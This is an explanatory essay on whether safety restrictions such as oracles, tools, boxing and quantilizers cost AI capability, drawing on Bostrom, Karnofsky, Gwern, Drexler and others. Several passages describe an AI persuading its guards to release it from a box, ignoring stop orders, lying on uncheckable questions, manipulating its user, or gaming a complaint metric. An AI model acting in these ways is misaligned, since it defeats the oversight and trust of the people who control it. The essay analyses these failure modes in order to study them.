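# Do safety restrictions make AI less capable? Bounded, oracle, genie and boxed designs compared with unrestricted agents

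## The restricted designs and how their cost is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to build AI systems that do not cause serious harm. Many of its proposals limit what a system can do, rather than trying to give it the right goals and then letting it act freely. For instance, the system may only answer questions, or only work inside a sealed-off computer. The comparison case is the agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions to reach a goal. The standard objection to restriction is that whoever deploys a restricted system will lose to a rival who deploys an agent of similar ability without the restriction.

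At the end of 2026, the best agents can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from measurements by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Agents do worse when the quality of their work can't be checked automatically. For example, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

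### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Most of the vocabulary comes from chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts advanced AI systems into four types. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarizes three of the definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. The definitions also cover modest systems. Grace points out that an AI that held an office job without taking over the world would be a sovereign, and a participant in the group's discussion offered search engines as present-day oracles, industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, a page from an online reference work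 on AI alignment, calls the genie a "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Bostrom's remaining type, the tool, is harder to define because two definitions are in use. Bostrom defines it as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. The older definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a 2012 essay that Grace's next set of notes, *Superintelligence 16*, quotes at length. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores several possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept, change or ignore. On his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well.

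Karnofsky's definition is more useful for measuring a loss of capability, because anyone can check whether a program executes its own recommendation. It is harder to determine whether anything inside a large program amounts to a goal, and people who agree on every fact about the program may still disagree about that. Karnofsky's definition also permits a clean comparison, since a program can do the same calculation and then either display the result or act on it.

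Two further restrictions can apply to any of these types. Boxing, which programmers usually call sandboxing, means running a system in an environment that limits what it can reach, such as files, networks or people. A capability bound deliberately limits what a system knows, how far ahead it plans, or how long it keeps searching for a better solution once it has an acceptable one.

Oracle and tool designs limit a system's outputs, a genie design limits the length of its mandate, a box limits its reach, and a capability bound limits its ability. Designers can combine these restrictions. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* proposed what amounts to a boxed oracle with a capability bound. The system would solve a stated problem on a fixed allowance of energy and then halt, with a meter and a circuit breaker on its power supply to enforce the allowance.

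The meaning of "unrestricted agent" depends on the restricted design it is compared with. An oracle should be compared with a system of the same underlying ability that is allowed to act, and a boxed genie with the same genie outside the box. Comparing a weak oracle with a strong agent mostly measures the difference between the two models rather than the effect of the restriction.

### One fault under each design

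Suppose a company's payment software starts charging some customers twice. A person or an AI has to notice the fault, find its cause, write and test a fix, install it in the live system and refund the customers. The designs divide that work as follows.

| Design | Who starts the work | Who finds the cause and writes the correction | Who installs it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | The system, under a standing instruction to keep payments working | The system | The system | It refunds the customers and looks for other faults |
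| Genie | An engineer, with the command to stop the double charges | The genie | The genie | It waits for the next command |
| Oracle | An engineer, who asks why the charges repeat | The oracle names a cause and, on request, writes out corrected code | The engineer | The engineer tests the answer and asks again if it fails |
| Tool | An engineer, who runs it on the code and the error records | The tool displays possible corrections with a score for each; the engineer chooses | The engineer | The engineer changes the settings and runs it again if need be |
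| Boxed agent | An engineer, who copies the code into the box | The agent, without access to customer records | The engineer, after reading the change | The engineer empties the box for the next job |
| Agent with a capability bound | An engineer, who cuts the job into pieces the agent can manage | The agent, piece by piece; the engineer joins the pieces | The agent or the engineer, depending on the bound | The engineer hands over another piece |

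In every row a machine does much of the diagnosis and the writing. The designs differ more in who starts the work and who finishes it, so how much a restriction delays the fix depends heavily on whether a competent person is at hand. The oracle may add only a few minutes if an engineer is already at the desk, but at three in the morning it may let the double charges continue for several hours. Grace argues more generally that a daily check would hardly slow a system that completes a vast number of tasks between checks, whereas requiring a person to understand every internal decision before the system proceeds could slow it drastically.

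Bostrom also observes that the types can imitate one another. An oracle can write instructions for whatever a genie would have done, and a genie that is only ever commanded to answer questions is in effect an oracle. He concludes that the types do not differ in their ultimate capabilities. If that is right, the restricted types can eventually achieve the same results, but with more time and labour and less convenience. This conclusion concerns superintelligent systems with patient users, however. It does not settle what happens when a task requires many small reactions to live data, with no time for a person to read each answer and type something in. Whether agents outperform tools for such reasons is a separate dispute.

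The payment example has a close counterpart in practice. Stripe's *Minions* (2026) describes coding agents at a company whose software handles well over a trillion dollars of payments a year. An engineer starts an agent with a chat message, and the agent works alone on an isolated machine. It then submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, which a second engineer reviews before it goes in. In Bostrom's terms, the agent is a genie in a box, and a person controls the final step. In the second part of the account, Stripe reports that the agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code.

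The box in this arrangement saves some effort as well as adding some. Stripe's agents cannot reach real customer data or the live payment services, so a mistake damages one replaceable machine at most. The company therefore lets them run with full permissions inside the box, without ever stopping to ask for confirmation. Stripe also gives them only a small selection of its nearly 500 internal software tools, because it believes agents work best with fewer. These are a company's statements about its own product. They include no count of failed requests and no trial of the same agents with access to the live system, so it remains unknown how much the box limits what the agents can accomplish, if at all.

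### The alignment tax

The forum LessWrong defines the alignment tax, also called the safety tax, as how much more it costs to build an aligned AI system than an unaligned one. A system is aligned, roughly, when it tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. The cost includes money, developers' time, additional computing and lost performance. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A box or a planning limit does not change a system's goals, so strictly speaking it does not align the system, but its cost can be measured in the same way, by comparing the safer system with the less safe one.

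LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the safer system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. The entry places the actual tax somewhere in between. The tax can also be negative if the safety measure improves the product.

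Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. Developers pay it when they accept the extra cost, either because somebody persuades them individually or, according to the EA Forum's entry, because they coordinate so that groups can pay it. The tax can be reduced by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In the payments company example, a rule that required every such company to have an engineer approve each change would be a way of paying the tax. Better automatic tests would reduce it by catching most bad corrections before an engineer had to read them. Paying depends on what competitors do, while a reduction helps a company whether or not its competitors follow.

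Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to measure performance taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23. If a safer model scores lower than a less safe one on some capability, it has a performance tax specific to that capability. The tax is T per cent if the safer model needs T per cent more computation while running to match the less safe model's score. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks. That is correct if the four come on top of a first attempt; if the first attempt counts among the four, the tax is 30 per cent.

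This unit suits a capability bound better than an oracle. More computation may well compensate for a short planning horizon, but no amount of it will let an oracle install the correction, because the oracle isn't permitted to. An engineer has to spend time installing it instead.

Leike separately counts a development tax, the effort and expense of making the model safer, and a time-to-deployment tax, the delay before release. For InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's own cost. The delay was about nine months the first time and later fell to about three as OpenAI reused data and code. The performance tax was negative for most uses, meaning that the training improved performance. On average, human judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of an original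 GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. However, OpenAI also recorded losses for InstructGPT on some standard tests of question answering and translation.

The tax a developer can bear depends on the setting. Leike thought even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch suppliers easily. A developer can bear a much larger tax on AI systems that work on alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise it only to 11 per cent.

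### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is about the same dependence on setting. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready as early or nearly as early. All three matter in most contests, but to very unequal degrees, as Kokotajlo illustrates with imagined futures.

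In one scenario, the first AI system past a certain threshold improves so fast that its owner gains control of events. The arrival date then decides nearly everything, so a project loses if its system arrives 100 days later, even if that system is twice as capable and half as expensive. In another, rival factions scheme against each other for almost a decade. Performance matters most there, because the side with the best AI advisers wins even if those advisers are expensive. In a third, billions of AI agents gradually take over the world economy. Cost becomes important because the designs that spread combine a low price with good work, while a year's delay would matter little.

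Kokotajlo applies the scheme to one restriction, the proposal to build AI systems that deliberately avoid large impacts on the world. Such a system would be a poor adviser in the struggle between factions, where advice is useful only if it changes something, but it could compete in the gradually changing economy. Kokotajlo offers these judgments as quick illustrations. Even if they are wrong, a designer still has to name the contest before calling a restriction competitive or uncompetitive.

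The usual objection to restricted AI is therefore incomplete. A testable version specifies the restriction, the task, the measure of performance and the system used for comparison, and states how much worse the restricted system does. A restriction may reduce performance in one such comparison but not in others. An oracle may diagnose the double charges as well as an agent would but still leave the company slower to fix them. A boxed agent may lose nothing on a fault that is visible in the code but never find one that appears only with real customer records. Neither result would show whether restrictions reduce capability in general.

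Losses also differ in whether they are necessary. Somebody always has to carry out an oracle's answer. Better engineering can shorten that step, but a system without it would no longer be an oracle. If a box takes an hour to set up, however, the delay comes from poor engineering. Stripe keeps a pool of machines running in advance so that an agent can have one within ten seconds.

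## Arguments that an agent will outperform a tool

Karnofsky proposed tools as a safer alternative to agents while GiveWell was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He discussed the idea in a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) then made the idea one of three main objections to the institute's work.

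The program sketched in the emails turns the user's request into a scoring rule and goes through the possible actions. For each one, a prediction function predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, and the rule scores that outcome. The last line reports the best action to the user. The 2012 essay reduced this to the two steps described earlier: calculate which action scores best, then either display it, as a tool does, or execute it, as an agent does. Karnofsky thought a tool like Google Maps was safe because, as he understood it, the software as a whole maximises no single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver.

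Karnofsky thought this restriction would reduce capability very little. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of artificial general intelligence. He therefore called the tool the default picture of how such a system would work. If he was right, the restriction removes only the execution, which a person can do instead.

Tallinn objected that a tool is only a few lines of code away from being an agent. A programmer could add a main loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next action and carries out each answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. Tallinn also expected rival groups to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly mattered, because whoever first switched on such a tool could ask it for superweapons and take control before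 anyone caught up. His argument that a tool could compete therefore depended on the tool arriving first. In a years-long contest between factions of similar strength, such as one Kokotajlo imagined, the delays from waiting for a person would add up.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later in 2012 that most software does not make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking permission. Factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that consults them, but programmers usually leave people out of the rest because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

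Yudkowsky also argued that the phrase "calculate which action" hides most of the difficulty. Karnofsky's sketch loops through all possible actions, but even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a planner for harder problems has to invent good options. His example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. A tool that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code, so its internal workings would look much like an agent's.

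Even displaying the reasons for a recommendation is hard. The full reason for a move by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree with billions of sequences. Most of a tool's safety comes from a person checking its advice. If the reasons are this complex, the person can take the advice on trust, which weakens the check, or insist on plans that a person can follow, which may exclude some of the best ones. In *Tools versus agents*, a post by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases. Anyone can choose correctly between those two, but the choice is much harder if the summary of a plan leaves out its worst consequence.

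Karnofsky had also suspected that AI researchers were unworried about advanced AI because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he reported that he had dropped this view, partly after getting to know the field better.

### The time a person takes

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes the fullest case against tools in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern makes an economic argument that agents are better at getting things done, and a more surprising argument that they are also better at thinking.

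The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a machine can speed up a share p of a job by a factor s, while the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), so the maximum speed-up depends only on 1 − p, the share of the work that can't be accelerated.

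Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, 10 of which a person spends approving the result. An AI system that does the other 50 minutes of work ten times faster finishes it in 5, so the whole job takes 15 minutes and is four times faster. If the system works a hundred times faster, the job takes 10.5 minutes and is 5.7 times faster. No system can make the job more than six times faster, because the 10 minutes of approval always remain.

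An agent that skips the approval needs 5 minutes at the lower speed and half a minute at the higher one. It therefore beats the supervised system by a factor of 3 in the first case and 21 in the second. The approval takes just as long in both, but its relative cost grows as the AI improves. This is why Gwern expects the pressure to remove people to increase with capability, to the point where a firm might prefer an agent that is worse in many other respects. Gwern's own example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the pair can never work more than twice as fast as they do now. (Gwern also puts the gain from eliminating a step that takes 10 per cent of the time at no more than 10 per cent; the law gives 11.)

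Amdahl's law applies to the time that one job takes from start to finish. A company that cares more about the number of jobs completed can run many at once and let them queue for approval. If each approval takes 10 minutes, one reviewer can approve 48 jobs in an eight-hour day, and a second reviewer doubles that. The company pays the reviewers' wages instead of losing output, although each customer still waits. If the company requires approval for only one job in ten, the average approval time falls to one minute and the ceiling on the average speed-up rises from 6 to 60. The economic argument is therefore strongest where every action needs approval and seconds matter, as in trading, and much weaker for software changes that can wait until morning.

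Human approval can also reduce accuracy. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, and still contributed a good deal to winning. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings. Gwern expects the same in other fields, as overseers lose the skill to check what they approve.

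That may happen later in other fields than in chess, where the program sees the entire position and the rules define winning, so a person has no private knowledge to add. An engineer who approves a change to payment software may know that a large customer has an unusual contract that appears nowhere in the code, and so could catch an error the AI missed. Experiments would have to measure how well people catch such errors.

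Finally, Gwern argues that buyers want results and treat advice as a substitute. A driver wants to reach the destination rather than have excellent directions, and an investor wants the profit from a trade rather than a tip that expires in microseconds. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters or correlated failures may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist and buyers to prefer them unless they are considerably worse.

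### Agency inside the computation

In addition to the economic argument, Gwern claims that an agent will be more intelligent than a tool, not just faster to use. Learning and reasoning involve constant choices about what to look at, how long to think and what to find out next, and a system that learns to make these choices well will outperform one that follows a fixed procedure.

A system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and a teacher tells it whether any given number lies above or below. If the numbers arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 answers to locate the threshold to within 0.001, but if it chooses them itself, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only 10. In general, the number of answers needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε with random examples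 and to the logarithm of 1/ε with chosen ones. Gwern cites a result of this form for active learning, in which a system requests the examples it expects to learn most from. Most practical gains are smaller. In statistics, experiments that direct their measurements to the most informative cases can be 50 per cent or more better than those that divide them equally.

Gwern argues that such choices help so much because most examples in a large collection are easy or repetitive. A system learns almost nothing from another thousand of them, but may learn a lot from one in an unfamiliar region. Records of human behaviour also lack the worst mistakes, because competent people avoid them. A Go program that learns only from human games may respond badly to certain terrible strategies, since no human player in the records ever tried them. Some successes are also too rare to turn up by chance. A data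 set of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, but a robot can learn to grip by trying a movement, keeping what worked and trying again.

Gwern's examples involve very different kinds of choice, however, and most of them are compatible with a system that only displays its answers.

| What the system chooses | Example | Can a tool do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to examine, and for how long | A translation program returns to the important words in a sentence | Yes |
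| Which examples to train on, and how much to change after each | Training concentrates on the cases the model gets wrong | Yes |
| Its own design | A search program tries out thousands of network designs | Yes, before release |
| Actions in a simulated world | A Go program plays against itself | Yes, before release |
| Which new facts to request | An image classifier asks for the labels it is least sure of | Yes, if a person answers |
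| Actions in the outside world | A robot practises gripping, or a website tests two designs on its visitors | Only by way of a person |

AlphaGo, the Go program of Google's laboratory DeepMind, shows that an AI can gain skill by acting in training without being able to act in the physical world when it is used. It first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to about professional level, and then surpassed every human player by playing simulated games against itself. In training it was an agent, since it made moves and learned from their results. But in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo displayed each move on a screen and a DeepMind employee placed the stone on the board. This delayed its moves by a few seconds but did not weaken its play.

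Gwern's main commercial example has the same structure. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a person would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its choices, so the recommender could account for how each suggestion affected later viewing. The lead researcher said this was the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern presents it as an agent replacing a tool, but the new system still shows a list of videos for the viewer to choose from, so by Karnofsky's definition it is a tool that benefited from an agent's training.

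Gwern anticipates some of this by arguing that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings. Google Maps only displays routes, but millions of drivers follow them and so change the traffic that the program then measures. Google presumably tests variations on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue, so Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's claim that nothing in the system maximises anything. It also shows that a tool can influence the world without acting itself if its users do what it suggests. But drivers can still refuse a route, which is the safety benefit of the restriction, and they still take time to read it, which is the drawback.

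The argument from intelligence thus counts against tools mainly in the last two rows of the table, where learning requires new facts from outside. Tools could be at a serious disadvantage in chemistry or medicine, because a system that proposes an experiment and waits a week for a laboratory to run it learns far more slowly than one that runs the laboratory itself. Gwern grants that the extra choices make systems harder to build and can require much more computation in training, and claims only that the eventual performance is better.

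### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can by limiting itself to communication, and it can do better when other actions would help.

In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(x) the value of following strategy x. Every strategy in T also belongs to A, so

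max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

An agent's options include all of a tool's, so its best option can't be worse than the tool's best. But Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help and, where it does, a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring.

An agent whose best strategy is better than a tool's can still do worse for years, because it has to learn that strategy first. Suppose an agent has to ruin 100 jobs to find out which actions are useful, and that this knowledge then raises the value of each later job by 2 per cent. It breaks even only after 5,000 further jobs. A company with 500 such jobs a year would do better with the tool for the first decade.

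A second gap lies between V, the value the owner cares about, and what the agent has learned to pursue. Suppose the payments company from the earlier example trains a system to reduce the number of complaints about double charges. The easiest way to do this is to hide the complaint form. A tool can only list that option, and an engineer will reject it. An agent with access to the website can carry it out, scoring better than the tool on the training measure while leaving the company worse off. The inequality still holds because some strategy available to the agent serves the company at least as well as the tool does, but the proof gives no reason to expect that training will find it.

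The proof also assumes that the two systems differ only in the restriction, but owners often treat them differently in other ways. They may trust a restricted system with resources that they would withhold from an unrestricted one. Stripe's boxed agents, for instance, have full permissions, whereas an agent outside the box might have to ask for approval before each command. In that case, neither system's set of strategies contains the other's, and the proof doesn't apply.

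The proof shows that, with the same resources, no tool can beat the best possible agent. It doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is, and the advantage may be zero. Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that a sufficiently good tool would itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast and could perhaps improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan may not make this explicit. It might involve copying the software into another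 design, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

One reader replied that a tool instructed to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan that creates such an agent. Another reader asked how anyone could estimate the likelihood of this failure without a specific design. Armstrong said he could construct a toy example in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, but conceded that working out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

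Whether an agent outperforms a tool depends on how the tool scores its plans. If the score counts only the distance of a route, an autonomous car scores no better than a human driver. If the score also penalizes the use of the driver's time, the autonomous car scores higher. A user who sees the tool's proposal for an autonomous car can still reject it and choose the best plan that leaves people in charge. The difference between the two plans' scores estimates how much performance the restriction loses on that task, provided that the tool reports both scores honestly.

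Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) similarly argues that the world keeps interfering with any long plan, so a system that succeeds at long tasks must notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to its original target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that the system brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense. He regards the link between success on long tasks and this kind of wanting as almost a tautology. He also claims, with less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on.

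A simple calculation supports the first claim. If a plan has 50 steps and each has a 98 per cent chance of going as predicted, the whole plan will go as predicted only 36 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the plan has to change along the way. An agent makes the change itself, while the user of a tool has to describe the new situation and ask for a new plan.

But the user of a tool also keeps returning to the target. A person and a tool that finish a long project together show the persistence Soares describes, although the tool may have no aim beyond the current question. His argument therefore shows that either the person or the AI has to keep pursuing the goal. If the person does, they must spend time on every surprise, a delay already covered by Amdahl's law. The argument also doesn't show that the goal must extend beyond the task. An agent can keep working on a software fix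 for a week and then stop, as a genie would.

### Bounded services and short horizons

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the most developed alternative to the single powerful agent. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that buyers want services, such as translation, a spacecraft design or patient care, and that no service requires every ability at once. Developers can therefore build many systems that each do a bounded task and combine them as needed. He calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services.

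Bostrom had already raised an objection in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes. The economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and the tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler answers that one of the services is the development of new services. AI systems already automate parts of AI research, such as the search for better network designs. As this automation spreads, the collection of services becomes able to acquire any skill on demand, which is most of what people mean by general intelligence. No single system has to improve itself or pursue goals in the wider world.

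He also argues that competition does not favour systems that pursue goals beyond their assigned task, because stronger optimisation on a bounded task narrows what the system does. A translation service may benefit from a wide knowledge of history and chemistry, but developers who optimise it for speed and quality will remove any computation that doesn't improve the translation.

Drexler would address the problem of human delay by moving people out of the inner loop. Basic AI research produces algorithms and components that don't affect the outside world directly, so it can run at full speed while people guide and monitor it. In terms of Amdahl's law, the human share of the waiting time falls to zero. However, people who monitor a process without pausing it may discover a fault only after later work has built on it. Drexler accepts that applications, which do affect people directly, often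 need repeated human involvement. He regards that involvement as part of the product, because a designer can't satisfy customers without learning what they want.

For decisions made while a system is in use, he separates tactics from strategy. He expects AI systems to take control of tactical decisions that reward speed, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI system that could make an excellent decision could equally well offer a set of excellent options. A leader under pressure could scan the list and choose by instinct. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear planners have done for decades.

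Drexler addresses the fear that a tool that gives advice would manipulate its user to get results. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the client adopts it, and an honest description persuades the client 40 per cent of the time while a slanted one does so 90 per cent of the time. An adviser that maximises expected results will slant the description, because that raises the expected value from 40 to 90. An adviser that maximises the plan's value assuming the client adopts it gets 100 with either description, so it has no reason to slant. The honest adviser gets fewer of its plans adopted, and Drexler admits that this may be a handicap in the market, where buyers can choose advice more for its appeal than its value.

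Drexler's argument defends tools less than it first appears to, because he counts stable, task-focused agents among his services. He argues against the single self-improving agent that pursues broad goals. In Bostrom's terms, he claims that a large collection of genies and oracles can match a sovereign, but he does not dispute that agents beat tools wherever speed decides the outcome. He also concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services may start to behave like an agent when developers connect them. Because many people want to build a general agent, and good services would make it easier, he expects one to appear unless somebody actively prevents it.

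The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question the value of long-term planning. In a chaotic world small unknowns grow quickly, so beyond a certain horizon additional intelligence hardly improves a forecast. If forecast errors double every month, a planner whose initial measurements are 1,000 times more exact than its rival's can forecast only about ten months further ahead. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI system with long-term goals would have little advantage over people who set the long-term goals themselves and use AI systems for short tasks. They expect AI to drive cars, write code and execute trades, and don't propose to stop it from acting.

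Barak has also answered Gwern's argument about intelligence by noting that most of the computation behind a language model such as GPT-4 went into predicting text, which requires neither acting nor waiting for a reward. He compared the resulting model to a forklift because it supplies most of the capability, and described the further training that turns it into a chatbot or an agent as a thin layer on top. That describes the models of 2023, and developers have since spent a much larger share of their computation on reinforcement learning. His argument still distinguishes how a system gains its knowledge from how people use it.

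The argument from unpredictability also favours agents in one respect. When forecasts fail quickly, a system gains more from reacting to events than from planning for them. If nobody can predict a market more than a second ahead, a plan for the year is of little use, but a program that can trade within that second will beat one that must first show its proposal to a person. Barak and Edelman's reasoning therefore supports limiting how far ahead a system plans, but not requiring a person to approve every action.

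## Formal designs that put a number on the restriction

People who argue about tools and agents rarely estimate how large the difference between them is, but a few researchers have described restricted systems precisely enough to calculate it. Most of their designs are meant to make an oracle safer, because an ordinary oracle is more dangerous than it looks.

### How an oracle's answers can do harm

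*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, analysed ways to control an oracle. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous, because it affects the world through the people who act on its answers.

A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a superintelligent oracle that has no limbs and communicates only by text from inside a shielded cage. It could still escape by persuading somebody to release it, and might do so by promising an end to disease or designing a useful machine with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare switch it off. As evidence, the paper cites five informal games in which Yudkowsky played the AI and another person guarded the box and would earn $10 for keeping it shut. Yudkowsky talked his way out in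 three of them. Five games with such low stakes are weak evidence, but most of the guards gave in even though they knew the other player would try to persuade them.

An oracle can also do harm without any hidden aim. If a user asks for a plan to reach some goal, the best-scoring plan may reach it in a way nobody wanted, and a user who follows that plan does the same damage as a genie that carried it out.

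Boxing is still worthwhile, according to the companion paper, because it rules out every escape that requires machinery and leaves only persuasion. A safe oracle should also be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about which values an autonomous AI should have, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

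In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares oracles, genies and sovereigns by the precautions each allows. An oracle allows every kind of boxing. A genie is difficult to box because it has to handle things in the outside world. Bostrom considers a genie that can build only within a walled-off space, but doubts that any wall would hold a superintelligence with tools and construction materials. He also sees little reason to take the risk, since an oracle could print a blueprint for people to inspect and build from.

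Bostrom regards a genie's apparent safety advantage over a sovereign, that its user can order it to stop, as largely illusory. The order works after an ordinary mistake, but a genie whose final goal has become completing the current command will ignore it. Previewing the results before the genie acts has a similar weakness. As *Superintelligence 15* points out, a preview has to leave out nearly everything about the future, so it helps only if the genie knows that a particular detail might bother the user. A genie that unknowingly misunderstands the user's values will not mention that detail.

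A sovereign can't be boxed, but it could protect against misuse by its owner. Whoever controls a superintelligent oracle or genie gains enormous power, whereas designers could in principle build a sovereign that favours nobody. Bostrom therefore declines to rank the types by safety. If the AI's own behaviour were the only danger, he would put the oracle first, because he expects its disadvantages in speed and convenience to be small compared with the gain in safety. Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law suggests that the speed disadvantage would grow as the systems became faster.

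The work that some precautions require is easy to calculate. Checking an oracle's answers, for instance, takes little work if the owner checks only a random sample, chosen after the oracle has answered. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all the answers are wrong, whether the oracle has given ten thousand or ten million. But this works only for questions where people can recognise a wrong answer, and a deceptive oracle could answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

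Bostrom suggests running several slightly different oracles that can't communicate, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree, since the oracles would find it hard to settle on the same lie. Running three oracles takes three times the computation of running one, a tax of 200 per cent in Leike's terms. The design also leaves some questions unanswered. If each honest oracle independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right answer, all three will find it only 73 per cent of the time.

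### Quantilizers

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action can go wrong even if the score is a good guide to most actions, because the top action may exploit something the score leaves out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether it might cause a crash. For such cases, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a capability bound called the quantilizer, which limits how hard a system optimises.

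A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The probabilities might reflect how often competent human traders choose each action. The system ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. If q is 1, the system imitates the traders. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action that any trader might take.

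A short derivation limits the harm this can do. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. Q(a) equals γ(a)/q for the actions the quantilizer keeps and zero for all others, so the quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the traders to take any given action. Let c(a) be the harm that the action causes, which can be zero but not negative. Then

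Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the last sum is the traders' expected harm. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. It describes the worst case, in which the quantilizer keeps every harmful action, as could happen if crashing the market were very profitable. If high-scoring actions are no more harmful than others, the quantilizer's expected harm is no higher than the traders'.

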